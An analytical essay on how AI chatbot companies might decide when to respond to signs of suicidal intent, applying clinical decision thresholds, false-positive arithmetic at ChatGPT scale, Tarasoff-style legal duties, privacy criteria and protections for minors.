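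How staff treat people probably affects which group they end up in. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. The coercion may not have caused the attempts, since the most distressed patients may have both resisted more and stayed in greater danger. The finding still gives services a reason to explain what is happening and offer choices, even when they won't let someone leave.

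A flag can also be wrong about how urgent the danger is and still identify someone who wants help. For example, a system might alert a school counsellor that a student may attempt suicide tonight, when the student has no such plan but has wished to be dead for weeks and has told nobody. The alert is a false alarm about imminent risk. Even so, it may help the student a great deal if the counsellor asks how things are going, whereas if a police officer takes them out of class, they may deny everything and never write about it again.

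## Deciding when to alert someone

The more harm a mistaken action would do, the surer a company needs to be before it acts. Weak evidence is enough to show a helpline banner, but sending the police to someone requires much stronger evidence. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis, and they have a formula for making it.

### A threshold for each response

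Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out how probable a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the rule using two quantities. *B* is the net benefit of acting on a true case, meaning how much better off that person is than if nobody had acted. *H* is the net harm of acting on someone who isn't a true case. If *p* is the probability that the person is a true case, acting is worthwhile when

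*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters. Nobody has measured it for chatbots, so the ratios here are invented:

| Response | Harm compared with benefit | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Message to a contact the user chose | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Police visit | 1 to 4 | 20% |

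A ratio of 1 to 4 means that four unneeded police visits do as much harm as one needed visit does good. Someone who thinks unneeded visits do more harm than that can use a different ratio, which gives a higher threshold.

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is above the 0.1% threshold in the banner row. On these numbers, OpenAI should show a helpline to everybody and wouldn't need a detector. But people would learn to ignore a banner they saw every day. A permanent link to crisis help in the app's menu would avoid most of that problem, and OpenAI could save the prominent banner for flagged conversations.

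### What the benefit depends on

*B* is large only if the response helps. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, the simulation that Spittal and colleagues cite, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) used trial results to calculate how high patients' risk must be for a response to be worth its cost. They assumed that safety planning with follow-up calls lowers the risk of a suicide attempt by 17%, and that cognitive behavioural therapy lowers it by 53% but costs about eleven times as much. The calls were worth their cost if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and the therapy if at least 1.7% would. Halving the assumed benefit of the calls doubled their threshold to 1.6%.

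Doctors accept similarly low thresholds elsewhere in medicine. Ross and colleagues point out that US guidelines recommend blood thinners for people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of a stroke passes 0.6% to 2%. The simulation counted the cost of care but left out any distress or stigma from being flagged, because nobody had data on it. It therefore supports phoning someone on weak evidence of risk, but it is little help in deciding when to send police, because most of the harm from a police visit falls on the person visited.

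The benefit can also be zero or negative, in which case no probability is high enough to justify acting. In the Allegheny County study, patients whose cases were borderline did worse if doctors held them in hospital. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2026) reports that, among US veterans who had attempted suicide in the past day, hospital care was associated with fewer later attempts, but found no such reduction among those who had only suicidal thoughts or whose attempt was two to seven days earlier. The study was observational, but it suggests that being more certain that someone has suicidal thoughts doesn't make hospital the right response.

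The ratio also depends on whose values are used. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. If someone police have hurt counts the harm of a visit three times as heavily, the ratio becomes 3 to 4 and the threshold rises from 20% to 43%. A doctor can ask a patient how they weigh these harms, but a company that sets one threshold for everyone has to guess.

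### The rule at the scale of ChatGPT

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate. If 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, express suicidal planning or intent, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1.08 million of them and misses 120,000. The table compares two levels of specificity, assuming one flag per person per week and staff who work 40 hours a week and spend five minutes on each flag.

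| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True flags a week | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 |
| False flags a week | 7,988,000 | 798,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | about 18,900 | about 3,900 |

OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between precision and recall when it published the 0.15% estimate. It compared the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI was explaining how it counts conversations, where a false positive only distorts a statistic. The same share of false positives would be much harder to defend if each one sent a message to someone's family.

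The second column assumes a better detector. If a company instead raised the alert threshold on the old detector, and sensitivity fell to 50%, the number of people missed each week would rise from 120,000 to 600,000.

Staffing can also push the threshold up. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (2023) reports that health systems choose thresholds partly by how many patients their staff can handle. A company with 500 reviewers could check 240,000 flags a week, fewer than 3% of those in the first column. It would have to ignore the rest or handle them automatically, however serious they were.

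A low predictive value doesn't by itself make a detector useless. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020) argues that health systems should judge a model by its net benefit, which is

net benefit = true flags − false flags × (*H* ÷ *B*)

At 99% specificity, banners have a net benefit of about 1,072,000, measured in units of one useful banner. Police visits have a net benefit of about −917,000, so they would do more harm than good.

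With 99.9% specificity, the same calculation for police visits gives a positive result, about 880,000, but sending police to 1.9 million ChatGPT users a week would be absurd. The probability used in the calculation has to refer to the danger that the response is meant to deal with. Police visits are meant for people who are about to act, but the calculation counts everyone who expresses planning or intent as someone a visit would help. If one in 20 people who express planning or intent were at imminent risk (another invented figure), only about 3% of the flagged users would be, far below the 20% threshold.

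The 57% is also an average across flagged users. Some have said they will kill themselves tonight, while others barely scored high enough to be flagged. For this reason, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) object in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* to treating everyone in a "high-risk" group alike, and want models to give each person a probability. A company could then apply the rule to individuals if the probabilities were accurate, but a classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% probability.

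### Asking the user first

Pauker and Kassirer's method has a second threshold for deciding when to run a further test. A doctor does nothing if the disease is very unlikely, treats at once if it is very likely, and orders a test in between. The easiest test for a chatbot is to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts and plans.

Suppose the detector with 99% specificity flags someone, so the probability that they are planning or intending suicide is 12%. Suppose also that 70% of people with such plans or intent say so when asked, and 5% of the others say yes because they misunderstand the question or are joking.

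| Answer | People a week | Probability of planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,155,400 | 65% |
| No | 7,912,600 | 4% |

If reviewers read only the conversations in which the user said yes, the company would need about 2,400 reviewers instead of 18,900. But 324,000 people with plans or intent would have said no. They would make up 4% of everyone who said no, which is still forty times the threshold for showing a banner, so the chatbot should keep offering a helpline after a denial.

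Those results depend on users trusting the chatbot. If users thought that answering yes might bring the police, and only 40% of those with plans or intent admitted it, the probability that someone who answered no had plans or intent would be 8%. The threat of a harsher response would make the company's test less informative.

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recommend asking users about their level of risk and responding in proportion. They base this on programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to spot a crisis, stay with the person and help them find care. Several contributors work or worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, but the advice matches what crisis lines already do.

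### Human review and chosen contacts

A reasonably good human reviewer would help a lot as a second test. If reviewers passed on 90% of the true flags and rejected 90% of the false ones, the share of correct flags would rise from 12% to 55%. Review also makes somebody responsible for the decision. However, it causes a delay, which lowers the benefit of acting for anyone in immediate danger, and reviewers can't ask the user anything. They would have more information if the chatbot asked questions first.

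Letting users choose a contact in advance reduces the harm of a false alarm, because the message goes to someone they trust. It probably also increases the benefit of a correct alert, because that person is more likely to respond well. This lower ratio of harm to benefit is why the table's threshold is 5% for a message to a chosen contact but 20% for a police visit. Trusted Contact also warns the user before anyone sends an alert, so someone writing a novel, for example, has a chance to explain.

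These measures work best as a sequence. The chatbot can offer a helpline on weak evidence, ask about suicide when it has some reason for concern, and pass the conversation to a reviewer if the answer is worrying. A reviewer who shares the concern can then alert the chosen contact. More people learn about the user's state of mind at each step, so each step should require stronger evidence than the last.

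### Does a therapist's duty apply to an AI company?

The rule weighs consequences, but many people think a company that knows about a danger has a duty to act on it. The usual legal model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told his therapists at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it, and four that recognise no such duty.

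Lior, a law professor, proposes a narrow version of the duty to protect for AI companies, which courts might extend to self-harm. She discusses a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior thinks so many flags could support a claim that Google had a duty to protect him, for example by restricting the account or alerting the authorities.

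The analogy with therapists is weak in several ways. A therapist can question a patient, watch how they answer and see them again next week, while a reviewer at an AI company has only the text. Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, that reviewers may lack the expertise, and that with so many users there would be many false positives. *Tarasoff* was also about protecting someone other than the patient. In a suicidal crisis, the person who confided is the one in danger, so an alert overrides the wishes of the person it is meant to protect.

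A badly written duty could also backfire. If companies were liable only for dangers they knew about, they might stop looking, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. Making them liable for every danger they missed might lead them to report far too many people. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* cites research on a similar problem in hospitals, where some institutions use risk assessments mainly to manage their own liability and so admit patients who may not benefit.

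A company that fears lawsuits will apply the rule using its own losses instead of the harm to the user. A death may cost it millions, while an unneeded police visit costs it almost nothing, so its threshold for alerting someone will be too low. Kaveladze and colleagues describe the same motive behind chatbots that stop talking to suicidal users and recite a hotline number. They suggest limiting liability for developers who can show that they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. That could help, but only if outsiders write the guidelines and check that developers follow them.

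As of October 2025, no US court had ruled on whether Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts, also covers text written by AI, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

A company that cannot examine the user can still have a duty of reasonable care, but the duty should fit what the company can do. It can test its detector, train the chatbot to ask about suicide and offer a way to reach a human, and have someone read the most serious flags. A general duty to call the police would require the company to judge whether the risk is imminent, which it usually can't do.

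### Privacy and consent

Lior argues that duties to disclose should be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because the companies' duties of confidentiality are weaker. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, argue instead that a company should have to justify any use of a conversation beyond answering it, because people confide in chatbots and companies have far more power and information than users do. This is the better starting point for suicidal users, who may expect confidentiality even where the law protects it only weakly.

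Cheon and colleagues set out eight criteria for when a company may report a private conversation to the authorities without a government request. The danger must be serious, a human must review the case, and the company must hand over only what is necessary. The company must also tell users in advance which facts it will use to decide whether to refer a case. The harm should also be imminent, with narrow exceptions. They recommend that companies report only dangers to other people to the police, and direct people at risk of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services that can reduce the danger. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and fear of coercion makes people hide suicidal thoughts.

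Two recent cases involving violence show the stakes when a company decides whether to call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not report it, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported messages in which she told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. If companies also reported suicidal users to the police, what those users had confided would go to people whose job is partly to investigate crimes.

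Cheon and colleagues checked 27 public documents from six US companies in October 2026 and found that only OpenAI stated that humans decide whether to make a referral. None disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral or said whether users learn of it afterwards. Anthropic's terms mention serious harm to "any person", which could include the user. The study didn't examine what the companies actually do, and three of its own authors made the judgments. Still, users often can't find out what might happen after they disclose something.

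The criteria don't cover alerts to relatives, but they are useful for judging Trusted Contact. The feature does well on human review, minimal disclosure and consent, which is a stronger protection than advance notice. It does worse on openness because OpenAI hasn't published what counts as a "serious safety concern".

Respect for autonomy has limits too. Someone in acute crisis may refuse help they would want a week later, and many patients held against their will later agreed with the decision. Kaveladze and colleagues put users' choices first but still want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back. Letting users choose a contact in advance avoids part of this conflict, because they decide while calm what should happen in a crisis.

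### Offering help without rating risk

Some clinicians would stop sorting people by risk. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) revisit a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that mental health services should work out what adequate care is and try to give it to every patient, which they call a universal precaution.

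The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion for help that is easy to provide and nearly harmless. If the threshold is below the base rate, as it was for the banner, everyone should be offered the help. A chatbot can ask anyone who seems distressed how they are coping, offer to help with a safety plan and mention a helpline, without first deciding that the person is high-risk.

The approach doesn't work for help that is scarce or intrusive. OpenAI can't have a human read every conversation, and it would be wrong to alert every user's family. Someone has to decide who gets these responses, which means judging danger to some degree, even if nobody records a risk category. England's guidelines are similarly ambiguous, since they reject risk prediction but still call for a risk formulation. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025) suggests that this ambiguity may be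 why the old assessments persist.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel also want to drop fixed categories, but would replace them with probabilities and with thresholds that depend on the treatment and the patient. For instance, a clinician might require a higher probability before suggesting admission for a patient with a lot of support at home. The two sides therefore agree more than their tone suggests. For a chatbot, the sensible combination is to offer basic help to anyone in distress and use estimates of danger only to decide which cases warrant a reviewer's time or an alert.

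### When the user is a minor

An alert usually does more good when the user is a child, because parents are legally responsible for their children and can often do more than a friend could, such as arranging treatment or staying at home that night. A 13-year-old's refusal of an alert also carries less weight than an adult's. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposals to adults and older adolescents, and say that younger children need stricter safeguards and less control over what happens. Lior would let a user's age affect whom a company has to warn.

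Home is sometimes the source of a teenager's danger. If, in most families, a false alert does one-ninth as much harm as a correct alert does good, an alert is justified when the probability of a crisis is above 10%. For a teenager whose parents would react violently to learning why their child is distressed, the harm could equal the benefit, which would raise the threshold to 50%. If even a correct alert would do more harm than good, no alert to those parents would be justified. Reviewers usually can't tell which kind of home it is. The chatbot could ask the teenager whether telling a parent would make things worse, and a second listed adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would give reviewers someone else to contact. ChatGPT's parental controls allow only one parent or guardian.

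Saltz and Leibowicz list as open questions how to balance teenagers' privacy with parents' rights and whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same protections. It would make more sense for protections to change gradually with age than suddenly at 18. A 17-year-old could have more say over who gets an alert, while a 13-year-old's parents would get one unless there was a reason not to tell them.

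Companies also can't be sure how old a user is. A teenager who claims to be an adult loses the protections meant for minors. If OpenAI carries out Altman's promise to contact the authorities about minors whose parents it can't reach, it could report an adult whom its software mistakes for a teenager. Companies should be more certain of a user's age before they take more forceful action.

A lower threshold helps only if the alert is sent. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (October 2026) covered a report that found failures in alerts to parents. If the fault lay in a step after classification, a more sensitive classifier would not have helped the affected families.
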